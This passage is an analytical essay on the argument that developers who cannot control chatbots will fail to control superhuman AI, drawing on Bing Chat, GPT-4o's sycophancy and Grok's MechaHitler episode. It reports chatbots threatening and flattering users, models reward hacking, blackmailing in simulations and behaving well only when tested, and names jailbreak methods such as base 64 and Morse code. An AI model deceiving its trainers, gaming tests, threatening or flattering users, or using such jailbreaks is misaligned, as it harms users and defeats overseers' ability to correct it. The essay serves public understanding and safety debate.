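# The argument that AI developers "cannot even control a chatbot"

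## How a chatbot's behaviour is set, and four things "control" can mean

Companies that sell AI chatbots have repeatedly failed to keep them from threatening users, praising Hitler or explaining how to commit crimes. Some people conclude that the same companies will also fail to control AI systems more capable than humans.

Scott Alexander made an early version of this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users had found that the chatbot would explain how to hotwire a car if they wrote the request in base 64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Alexander complained that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". People with the same worry later had more vivid examples in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 2025.

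The argument's conclusion is about superhuman systems, meaning AI systems more capable than the best humans at most tasks that matter, including planning and persuasion. The nearest established term is artificial general intelligence, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Such a system would probably also be an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as code, files or a browser, whereas a plain chatbot answers and then waits for the next message. Alignment, a term often used alongside control, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, or people generally, intend. A developer may still have some control over a badly aligned system, such as the ability to switch it off.

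How much the argument proves depends on what "control" means, and that is hard to define without knowing how anyone influences a chatbot. Developers train a chatbot rather than writing its answers as lines of code, a process OpenAI compared to training a dog in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023).

### The layers that set behaviour

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and trains a model to predict the next piece of text. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights, and training changes these slightly after each wrong prediction. The model learns grammar, facts, some reasoning and the writers' prejudices from billions of sentences. It will continue a recipe or a racist pamphlet with equal fluency, and Anthropic,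 which makes the Claude chatbots, describes it as a document completer in *How AI gets its character*.

Only the developer can redo this stage, and it rarely wants to. Bengio and colleagues put pretraining at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can filter the text beforehand, but filtering seems to work better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for removing a narrow behaviour. What comes out is hard to foresee in detail. "You just don't know what you just made," wrote Holden Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*

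Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, turns the document completer into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answers, and the company updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters follow guidelines that cover categories of request, because nobody can list every input in advance. The model has to generalise from the rated examples to all other inputs.

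The developer controls this layer, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights and retrains it. Changes arrive at the pace of product releases, and OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year. A developer can usually push the model in the direction it wants, but the changes can have unwanted side effects. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that had each looked like an improvement on their own. Its early assessment was that the combination had helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The tests before launch had looked good, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

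A stranger side effect is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), fine-tuned models answered worse on test questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 pairings of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but varied across questions, and they could predict some of that variation from activity inside the model before fine-tuning. A developer could use this to decide what to test, but a correlation of −0.73 leaves roughly half the variation in the ranking unexplained, and the developer must already have a question to apply the method to.

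The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message and can change without retraining. It might set the chatbot's name, tone and limits. Businesses that build products on someone else's model also write system prompts, within bounds. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes hard rules that neither those businesses nor their users may override. An edit to the system prompt can go live the same day. When the sycophancy became obvious on a Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. Such easy editing also creates a risk. In May 2025 an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's code review, as the company admitted in a statement included in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

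Prompts set a chatbot's style more effectively than they set limits on it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined the internal processing of 17 language models and found that instructions about persona and format deeply reorganised it, while safety instructions barely affected it, even though traces of them were detectable throughout the network. The largest of those models had 72 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the biggest commercial systems. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on such instructions, includes studies in which models obeyed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones, and others in which the effect was unstable over long conversations. Detailed prompts can still help considerably. In tests for *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude greatly reduced unwanted habits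 left over from fine-tuning, but didn't eliminate them.

Many chatbots also fetch text while answering, by searching the web or opening a document. The developer decides when the chatbot searches, but other people write the text it finds and can change it at any time, which makes this layer the hardest to predict. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname in July 2025, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained that the model had searched because it had no surname, in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), and responded by editing the prompt. Attackers exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in a page that the model will process, a technique called prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues show that the rate at which such attacks succeed within ten attempts fell across models released from May 2024 to August 2025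 but remained relatively high.

The last method is the output filter, separate software that checks an answer before anyone sees it and blocks what it classes as harmful. Whoever runs the product can add one quickly. Within about a day of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (PinkNews, *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself*, 2025). Bengio and colleagues judge filters very effective against accidental harm, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Filters also leave the model unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

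### One offensive question, from start to finish

When a user asks a social network's chatbot "Was Hitler right?", the chatbot's software assembles one text that starts with the system prompt, may include the surrounding thread and some search results, and ends with the question. The model extends that text with an answer, and a filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

An answer that praises Hitler could start at any of these points. The pretraining text included historians' work and very likely also propaganda and forum threads that praise him, so the model can produce similar praise. Fine-tuning ought to have made this very unlikely, but perhaps it did so only for phrasings close to the rated examples, or perhaps raters rewarded agreeableness so heavily that the model agrees with a user who has just said he admires Hitler. The system prompt might tell the chatbot to match the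 tone of the thread, which is harmless under a football post but not under a post praising Hitler. The faulty instruction may also be an old one. By xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update in July 2025 accidentally restored old instructions to Grok and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. The search results might include an extremist page that the model summarises too faithfully. The filter may catch slurs but miss praise written in an academic style.

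All of these look the same in a screenshot, but they need different repairs. Deleting a bad instruction solves the problem, whereas a tendency that came from fine-tuning needs new training, and a prompt edit or filter will only hide it.

### Four senses of control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. This definition combines abilities that a developer can have separately, and it omits two that matter to the argument.

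*Steering typical behaviour* means shifting what the chatbot does in most conversations, such as how polite it is or which requests it normally refuses. Developers have a lot of this kind of control. Even Karnofsky, who found the Bing Chat affair disturbing, expected the chatbot to calm down because he considered changing an AI's behaviour "straightforward", though he added that the change might give false reassurance.

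*Guaranteeing behaviour on every input* is a much stronger requirement, because no message may bring out the forbidden answer. Jailbreaks, user inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it not to do, usually expose the lack of a guarantee. People have jailbroken models by writing a request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is scarce in the training data, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or putting it in the past tense. Many current models resist most of the older methods, according to Bengio and colleagues, but new ones keep appearing, and one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

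Alexander's post gives a rough calculation of why patching might never finish. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence, and had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that each further 6,000 would halve it again. At that rate, 60,000 examples would cut failures to about a thousandth of their starting rate (ten halvings, or 1/1,024), but no finite number would eliminate them. A thousandth is a very good result for typical behaviour, but a product that gives a billion answers a day and fails once in a million still fails a thousand times a day.

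Testing does not provide the guarantee either. Bengio and colleagues note that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Two behaviours of recent models make testing harder. In evaluation awareness, a model recognises that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a task's measure in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledges in its post on the Model Spec that training can never cover every possible behaviour, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons.

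*Stopping or undoing* covers switching a chatbot off, withdrawing a feature, and rolling back, which means replacing a misbehaving version with an earlier one. OpenAI's full rollback of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o took around 24 hours. This kind of control depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

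*Understanding what training produced* means being able to explain why the model behaves as it does and predict what it will do in new situations. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output because a model spreads information across billions or trillions of parameters.

A developer can have the first and third of these abilities without the other two, and OpenAI's trouble with goblins is a low-stakes example. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. The rise did not look alarming, and OpenAI found a cause only months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit worse. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets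 OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage nerdiness had scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers that did not. OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples can spread such a habit further.

OpenAI had plenty of ways to steer and to stop its chatbot's behaviour. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it could not guarantee that the next model would be free of the habit. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy option. Employees noticed this in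 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. OpenAI's understanding came late and was only partial. It learned which reward had encouraged the habit during training, but that does not explain what happens inside the network. The habit was also unusually easy to trace, because uses of the word "goblin" can simply be counted.

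## The argument and its premises

People were drawing lessons about superhuman AI from misbehaving chatbots well before ChatGPT. In March 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot designed to talk like a teenage girl on Twitter, after about 16 hours, because users had got it to post racist abuse and Holocaust denial. In the LessWrong forum discussion *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, several commenters thought there was very little to learn, because Tay parroted text and had no idea what a Nazi was. One of them wrote that if you paint a Chinese flag on a wolverine and poke it, it will bite, but a country worried about China should not therefore invest in muzzles.

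Another commenter thought Tay's failure was informative about the people behind such systems rather than the technology, because the people who develop, promote and pay for a Twitter bot are comparable to those who will do the same for far more powerful systems. Someone hoped companies would put much more effort into the safety of a superhuman system than into that of a Twitter bot. People still disagree about whether such a failure is evidence about the technology or about the people in charge of it.

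### Alexander's essay

ChatGPT made the argument more serious because OpenAI had clearly tried to control it. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten starts with a pattern he had seen before, in which a company launches a chatbot, journalists trick it into saying "I love racism", and the company withdraws it or promises to do better. OpenAI wanted to avoid this and put a great deal of work into RLHF, the best technique it had.

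ChatGPT still misbehaved, sometimes in ways no human would. Besides explaining how to hotwire a car in base 64, it would, by Alexander's account, reveal nuclear secrets to anyone who asked in the cutesy spelling of online furry fandom, and tell stories about Hitler if the request began with what looked like a computer command. He thought this refuted the old reassurance that an AI only does what its programmers tell it to do, since nobody at OpenAI had programmed it to do any of this. He also doubted that more intelligence would help. When users had ChatGPT play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding advocate of AI safety, it explained in character why what it was doing was wrong and then did it, though he mentioned rumours that more capable models in development were a little better.

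Training can also do harm even when it works. Alexander supposed that OpenAI's raters wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and pointed out that these aims conflict. ChatGPT made up an answer when it had none, apparently because a confident reply seemed helpful. It also gave a false answer about whether men are taller than women on average, apparently because the true one might offend. Penalising one fault can therefore push a model towards another. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 looks like a later example.

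Alexander's last worry was about systems much more capable than the ChatGPT of 2022. RLHF can only reward and penalise the behaviour that raters see. A system that understands this, and doesn't want to be changed, could behave well in training and differently afterwards. He thought that ChatGPT was too stupid to do this and that OpenAI's method was totally unprepared for a system that could.

He would have minded this much less if the developers had a better technique in reserve for the day when AI systems run vital infrastructure, but they freely admitted to him that they did not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a similar account in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. People at the companies tell him that they don't know how to solve the control problem and aren't really working on it. The claim that they aren't really working on it is hard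 to reconcile with the amount of alignment research that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI would probably fix its public-relations problem. By releasing ChatGPT, the company had gotten members of the public to find thousands of bad prompts without paying them, and it could now train against those prompts. He expected chatbots to end up about as secure as ordinary computer systems, which an intelligence service or a few obsessives can break but everyone else uses as intended. This was a good forecast, since most of the old jailbreaks now fail on many models and determined attackers keep finding new ones.

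Alexander predicted that chatbots would become better behaved, so their improvement does not count against his argument. He argued that correcting failures as they appear "falls apart" under either of two conditions. The first is that a single failure would be disastrous, in which case there might not be a next version to correct. The second is that the AI behaves well only while someone is watching, which leaves its trainers with no bad behaviour to penalise. His prediction also makes the argument harder to test, since the good behaviour of today's chatbots fits it as well as the bad behaviour did. Alexander was less pessimistic than some, and hoped that the first serious failures would be small enough for companies to notice and change course.

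### Bing Chat, Grok and the later statements

Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users and professed love to another in February 2023. Karnofsky did not think it posed any risk of global catastrophe, and he doubted that it had developed goals of its own. His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story found in its training text, perhaps because Microsoft had used less of the training that makes a chatbot polite. He was disturbed that he had to guess. Companies were racing to build ever larger "digital brains" without a clear explanation of why this one behaved as it did. He expected such systems to eventually be powerful enough to defeat humanity if something turned them towards that goal. Karnofsky was relying on tweets and news articles, though, and Microsoft may have known more than it published.

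Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 gave Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a starker example. *No, Grok, No* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects his posts. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody had predicted in 2005 that an AI company would accidentally make its system proclaim itself MechaHitler, he would have thought they were exaggerating their pessimism. The strength of the example depends largely on whether the result was an accident. Another user replied that xAI had succeeded at alignment, because Grok merely reflected Musk's own views. Yudkowsky answered that Musk neither intended the result nor benefited from it, since it alienated powerful people and made his campaign against "woke" AI look bad. Mowshowitz agreed, although he considered Musk's actual aims fairly vile. In another post, Yudkowsky mocked the industry for training on "unfiltered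 sewage" because filtering might cost 2% more. That criticizes the industry's thrift but doesn't show that controlling a chatbot is hard.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, brought the argument to a wider public with a video about the episode. The title of the accompanying post, *If we can't control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* (2025), summarizes the argument. In the video, *MechaHitler*, the presenter says that offensive language from chatbots isn't his main concern. He thinks the episode showed too little control and too little caution, and he gives three reasons to expect worse: more powerful and autonomous systems may arrive soon, nobody can reliably control such systems, and competition gives companies little reason to be careful. He imagines an agent as vulnerable as Grok was to an accidental change in its system prompt and to manipulation by strangers.

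Two of the people he interviewed explain why better intentions might not be enough. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author, points out that when a chatbot threatens a reporter, engineers cannot open the code and turn off a "threaten reporters" setting. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that companies are playing "on easy mode" because today's failures are obvious, while a future system might subtly sabotage technical systems that people depend on.

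The video gives much stronger evidence that xAI was careless than that AI developers cannot control their chatbots. At the time of the episode, xAI had published no safety research, and the presenter could find only two dedicated safety researchers there. The company released Grok 4 within about a week of its final training run. A viewer may well conclude from this that xAI was reckless, and for the same reason hesitate to conclude that a careful company would have failed too.

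MIRI makes the broadest case in a 2026 memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It begins with OpenAI's 2023 statement that its alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. MIRI then argues that developers grow modern AI systems through automated training and don't understand the result well enough to repair it. Musk tried to fix Grok by changing its system prompt, failed, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. xAI eventually instructed Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects. MIRI considers this typical of how engineers patch one symptom at a time with little idea of the cause.

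The memo then moves beyond offensive chatbots. One study it cites estimates that about 76,000 conversations a day have severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. Other studies found models blackmailing officials in simulated workplaces, cheating on programming tasks, or recognising tests and behaving innocently to pass them. The last finding bears directly on Alexander's second condition, which was hypothetical when he wrote. By including agents, MIRI avoids arguing directly from a rude chatbot to a superhuman system, but some of its most alarming examples come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke misbehaviour. MIRI also overstates its case when it writes that a few words are enough to jailbreak every AI system to date, since many of the older tricks have stopped working.

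### Three versions of the argument

These writers use much the same words for three different arguments, and most of them use more than one.

The most common version is that developers have failed at the easier task and so will fail at the harder one. *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) asks how likely developers are to control AI systems smarter than humans if Musk cannot reliably stop Grok from making sexualised edits of people's photographs, even after a backlash. This reasoning works if developers were trying to control the chatbot and if both tasks require the same ability. If the tasks require different abilities, developers who fail at the first may still succeed at the second.

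In another version of the argument, the problem is that developers do not understand what they build. Karnofsky, Soares and MIRI all argue this way. They treat an incident as a symptom of that lack of understanding, so a harmless oddity such as ChatGPT's goblins supports the argument almost as well as praise of Hitler. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that really wants to help and an AI with stranger drives that usually coincide with helpfulness will both be pleasant in ordinary use, so people have to look at unusual cases to tell them apart. They rely most on ChatGPT's encouragement of users' delusions. When asked, ChatGPT will say that encouraging delusions is harmful, yet it has encouraged them in long conversations.

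They admit they can only speculate about the reason. The model may have aims other than friendliness, or it may in some sense lose access to what it knows six hours into a conversation, which would be much less sinister. Not understanding a system is also different from being unable to control it. Nobody can trace a dog's behaviour through its brain, but people train dogs well enough to guide the blind. This version of the argument therefore needs the further premise that superhuman systems are different, perhaps because trial and error is too dangerous with them or because they could deceive their trainers.

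The remaining version is about conduct, and holds that careless companies will release dangerous systems whether or not a careful company could have made them safe. This is close to what the commenter on Tay had in mind, and Gary Marcus states it clearly in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (2025). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wrote that nothing about such models made Grok's antisemitic and sexually violent output inevitable, and that most of its major competitors did not produce such output without determined jailbreaking. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity to about 3%, mainly because he thought Musk combined enormous power with recklessness and poor control over his own AI. Marcus also goes beyond this version, since he thinks no company can build alignment from training data alone.

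Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that we can't count on reckless companies being too incompetent to build anything very dangerous, because cutting corners often benefits a company. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, Boeing played down a flaw in the 737 MAX that led to two crashes and 346 deaths, and both remain giants of their industries. But both were already established, so their survival is weak evidence about who will develop a new technology first. xAI is a better example. According to 80,000 Hours, it caught up with the leading developers within two years of its founding, and it received the worst safety score among them from the monitoring group AI Lab Watch.

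The argument from the easier task and the argument from carelessness tend to undermine each other when they rest on the same incident. The more negligent xAI was, the less Grok's behaviour shows about what a competent team could do with the same methods. Mowshowitz calls Grok's failure a "Skill Issue", avoidable by people who know what they are doing. He says some people take this to mean that someone will solve the problem, but he expects such problems to persist. Yudkowsky and Soares hold both positions but keep them separate. They believe that no team could safely build a superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that even if one could, today's companies would almost inevitably get it wrong.

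### The four premises

Spelled out, the common version has four premises:

1. The behaviour was a failure of control. The developer did not want it and failed to prevent it.
2. It shows the limits of the methods, not of one company's effort.
3. Quick repairs do not remove the problem.
4. Controlling superhuman systems with these methods is at least as hard as controlling chatbots.

The conclusion is that without new methods developers will fail to control superhuman systems.

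"Control" must mean the same thing throughout the argument. Almost any successful jailbreak shows that a developer cannot guarantee behaviour on every input, so in that sense the first premise is easy to establish. But the conclusion is then only that developers won't be able to guarantee the behaviour of superhuman systems either. People accept the lack of a guarantee in chatbots, so the conclusion is alarming only if a lapse by a superhuman system would do far more harm, which is Alexander's first condition. That is a separate premise, and chatbot incidents provide no evidence for it. The argument would be stronger if Grok's behaviour showed that xAI could not even steer what its chatbot typically did, but that is much harder to show.

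Chicago Policy Review defends the second premise by arguing that scandals bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so companies have strong reasons to prevent them, yet the scandals continue. This is some evidence, but a company may want to launch quickly more than it wants to avoid scandal. Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* journalist whom Bing Chat told to leave his wife, describes this pressure in the 80,000 Hours video. He thinks that with billions of dollars at stake, companies have become more likely to ship a risky model and work out the safety problems later. Alexander's example supports this premise better than Grok does, because he could point to the effort OpenAI had made. Bing Chat is ambiguous evidence. Evan Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) expresses surprise at how bad the fine-tuning seemed, which suggests poor work, but it also raises the "scary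 hypothesis" that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

Critics mostly attack the last two premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on behalf of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI. They say that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. MIRI sees patching as a sign of ignorance, but they say that cars and aeroplanes became safe in the same way. They also expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power at which people can still notice and correct problems. If so, Alexander's first condition might not be met until developers had already had a lot of practice.

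The other two versions need less than all four premises, or need them in a weaker form:

| Premise | The easier task failed | Developers do not understand what they build | Careless companies release anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failure of control | Needed | Only that the behaviour surprised the developer | Only that the company failed to prevent it |
| 2. Limits of the methods | Needed | Needed, for methods of explaining and predicting a model | Not needed |
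| 3. Repairs do not remove the problem | Needed | Only that repairs do not bring understanding | Only that the company's habits survive the repair |
| 4. Superhuman systems are at least as hard | Needed, for control as a whole | Needed, and control must depend on understanding | Only that superhuman systems need care, and that a careless company can build one |

An objection can therefore defeat one version of the argument but not another. If another company had easily avoided Grok's failure, the failure would no longer support the argument from the easier task, but it would give some support to the argument from carelessness. The complaint about understanding would still apply after a perfect repair if the engineers could not say why the repair worked.

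The argument from carelessness also has a different conclusion, that superhuman systems will be unsafe unless someone restrains the companies. Better methods would not help if the worst company ignored them. As 80,000 Hours puts it, "we're only as safe as our least safe AI company". Marcus therefore asks for regulation, liability and auditing. Chicago Policy Review, which relies mainly on the technical argument, also asks for third-party testing and liability, but neither would supply the alignment methods it says are missing.

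### Claims the argument does not need

None of the versions requires today's chatbots to be capable of catastrophe or to have hostile intentions. Karnofsky denied the first and doubted the second. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that current models have alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues respond that antisemitism and flattery are human traits. The argument from the easier task would survive even if Barnett and colleagues were right, because a system that imitates the worst people on the internet against its developer's wishes is still outside that developer's control in at least one respect.

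The argument does not require that a superhuman system would misbehave as Grok did. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that lessons from current language models will carry over to superintelligence, since a new kind of algorithm, or AI systems that modify themselves, might make those lessons obsolete. This caution also weakens their own use of Grok and Bing Chat, because if future systems may be so different, the failures of current systems are weaker evidence about them, just as good behaviour is.

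Going from loss of control to human extinction is a further step in the argument. Losing control of a system might lead to a financial loss, a disaster or the end of humanity, depending on what the system can do and what it is doing when control fails. MIRI takes this step explicitly, writing that many experts expect a rogue superintelligence to destroy every nation unless there are breakthroughs. Marcus finds the failures at xAI disturbing but puts the probability of extinction at 3%.

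Finally, the claim that present methods will fail is weaker than the claim that all methods must. The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the stronger claim in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American that also begins with chatbots threatening people. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until I gain power over them, then lie". Both fit every observation made before the system gains power, so he concludes that no test can tell which rule a model has learned. No test could rule out the second rule for a truthful person either. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about a coworker whose home-made cookies could always be part of a plan to poison the office. People eat the cookies because they have no particular reason to suspect poison. Arvan accepts the comparison with people, and suggests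 controlling AI systems as societies control their members, with police, military and social practices. Alexander's complaint in 2022 was only that the companies had no better technique, and new research could change that.

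## Three incidents cited as evidence

Three of the incidents cited for the argument are documented well enough to compare: Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 and xAI's Grok in July 2025. Most of the evidence about what the chatbots wrote comes from screenshots, which people share because they are shocking, and most of the evidence about causes comes from the companies. OpenAI explained its incident in some detail, but Microsoft published only a few paragraphs, so outsiders pieced together much of the Bing story from news leaks, employees' tweets and the chatbot's writing style.

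### Bing Chat, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, which it called a "copilot for the web". Microsoft suggested using it to plan an anniversary trip to Europe or to check whether an Ikea loveseat would fit into a Honda Odyssey. A limited group of users got early access, and some were soon quarrelling with the chatbot.

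Mowshowitz collected many of these conversations in *AI #1*. Bing called Marvin von Hagen a potential threat because he had tweeted its confidential rules, and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you". When another user asked where *Avatar 2* was showing, Bing insisted that it was still 2022, argued about the date and wrote, "You have not been a good user." When an Associated Press reporter asked Bing to explain its earlier mistakes, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

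The best-known conversation was Kevin Roose's, which lasted two hours and left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. Roose asked Bing about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the side of a personality that people hide. Bing listed destructive acts such as hacking into computers and spreading propaganda, and then a stock refusal replaced the list. When Roose asked what might hypothetically satisfy the shadow self, a similar list appeared. Later he asked for a secret, and the chatbot said that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. It kept telling him he was unhappy in his marriage.

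Bing evidently had an output filter, but it acted only after the user had seen the text. It removed the most violent passages but left the declarations of love. Roose and many of the others had gone looking for strange behaviour, but the person who wanted to see *Avatar 2* had not.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft offered two explanations in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to reflect the tone of the person asking, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. That fits Roose's two-hour conversation fairly well, but not a quarrel that began with a request for cinema times.

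Neither explanation accounts for the contrast with ChatGPT, which was hard to provoke into threatening anyone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed the safeguards OpenAI had built. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested that Microsoft had never had them. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, Gwern argued that Bing Chat ran on some form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues without the usual RLHF.

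Gwern had only indirect evidence. Microsoft had described the model as more powerful than ChatGPT. Its prose sounded nothing like ChatGPT's and was repetitive, like that of a model straight out of pretraining. ChatGPT had been public for only two and a half months, which Gwern thought was too little time for Microsoft to copy OpenAI's RLHF process and fit the result into a search engine.

The theory also explains why the chatbot could be pleasant one minute and vicious the next. A model fine-tuned only on dialogues can still imitate almost anyone in its pretraining text. It answers ordinary questions normally, but if the conversation starts to read like a quarrel, the most likely continuation is more quarrelling, and each hostile reply makes the next one more hostile. RLHF penalises such replies, which teaches a model to return to being polite. Bing could also search the web, where people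 were by then posting its strangest answers, so a question about Sydney might bring those answers back into the text the model was continuing.

In March, Microsoft confirmed in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that Bing had been running "an early version" of GPT-4 for five weeks, but it did not explain how it had trained the model. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses and had wanted more time to train the model, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* recounts.

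Gwern took the warning as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But a New Yorker article based on interviews at Microsoft describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, which is RLHF. Gwern suspects that this work came after the scandal and that the article got the order wrong. He may be right, but although it is confirmed that Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4, the claim that it skipped RLHF is still a plausible inference.

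Microsoft did test the chatbot. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering, described a simulator in which the model played a hostile user and held thousands of conversations with Bing. Software then checked the conversations for harmful answers. Her example was a request for help planning an attack on a school. Mikhail Parakhin, a manager on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues, and that the hostility was "a genuine surprise". He added that Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without a single complaint of this type.

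At least one user had reported hostile replies before the new Bing launched. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, wrote on Microsoft's own support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post still online but could not confirm that the replies were authentic. If they were, an example of the problem had been on Microsoft's website for almost eleven weeks before the launch.

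Microsoft responded in a statement to Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that the lessons had informed the new Bing. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 there. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, which summarised a separate New Yorker investigation, it did so without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The company at first denied using GPT-4 in those tests but confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

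*Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) dates the first article about the leaked rules to 10 February and Roose's article to 16 February. The next day, in a second *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft also restricted what Bing would write about itself.

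Microsoft never took the chatbot offline, and within weeks it had raised the limit to six turns and let users choose between "precise", "balanced" and "creative" tones. By the end of March the limits were 20 turns per conversation and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's chatbot failed in the opposite direction by becoming too nice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company wanted an update to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. It made no announcement because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle.

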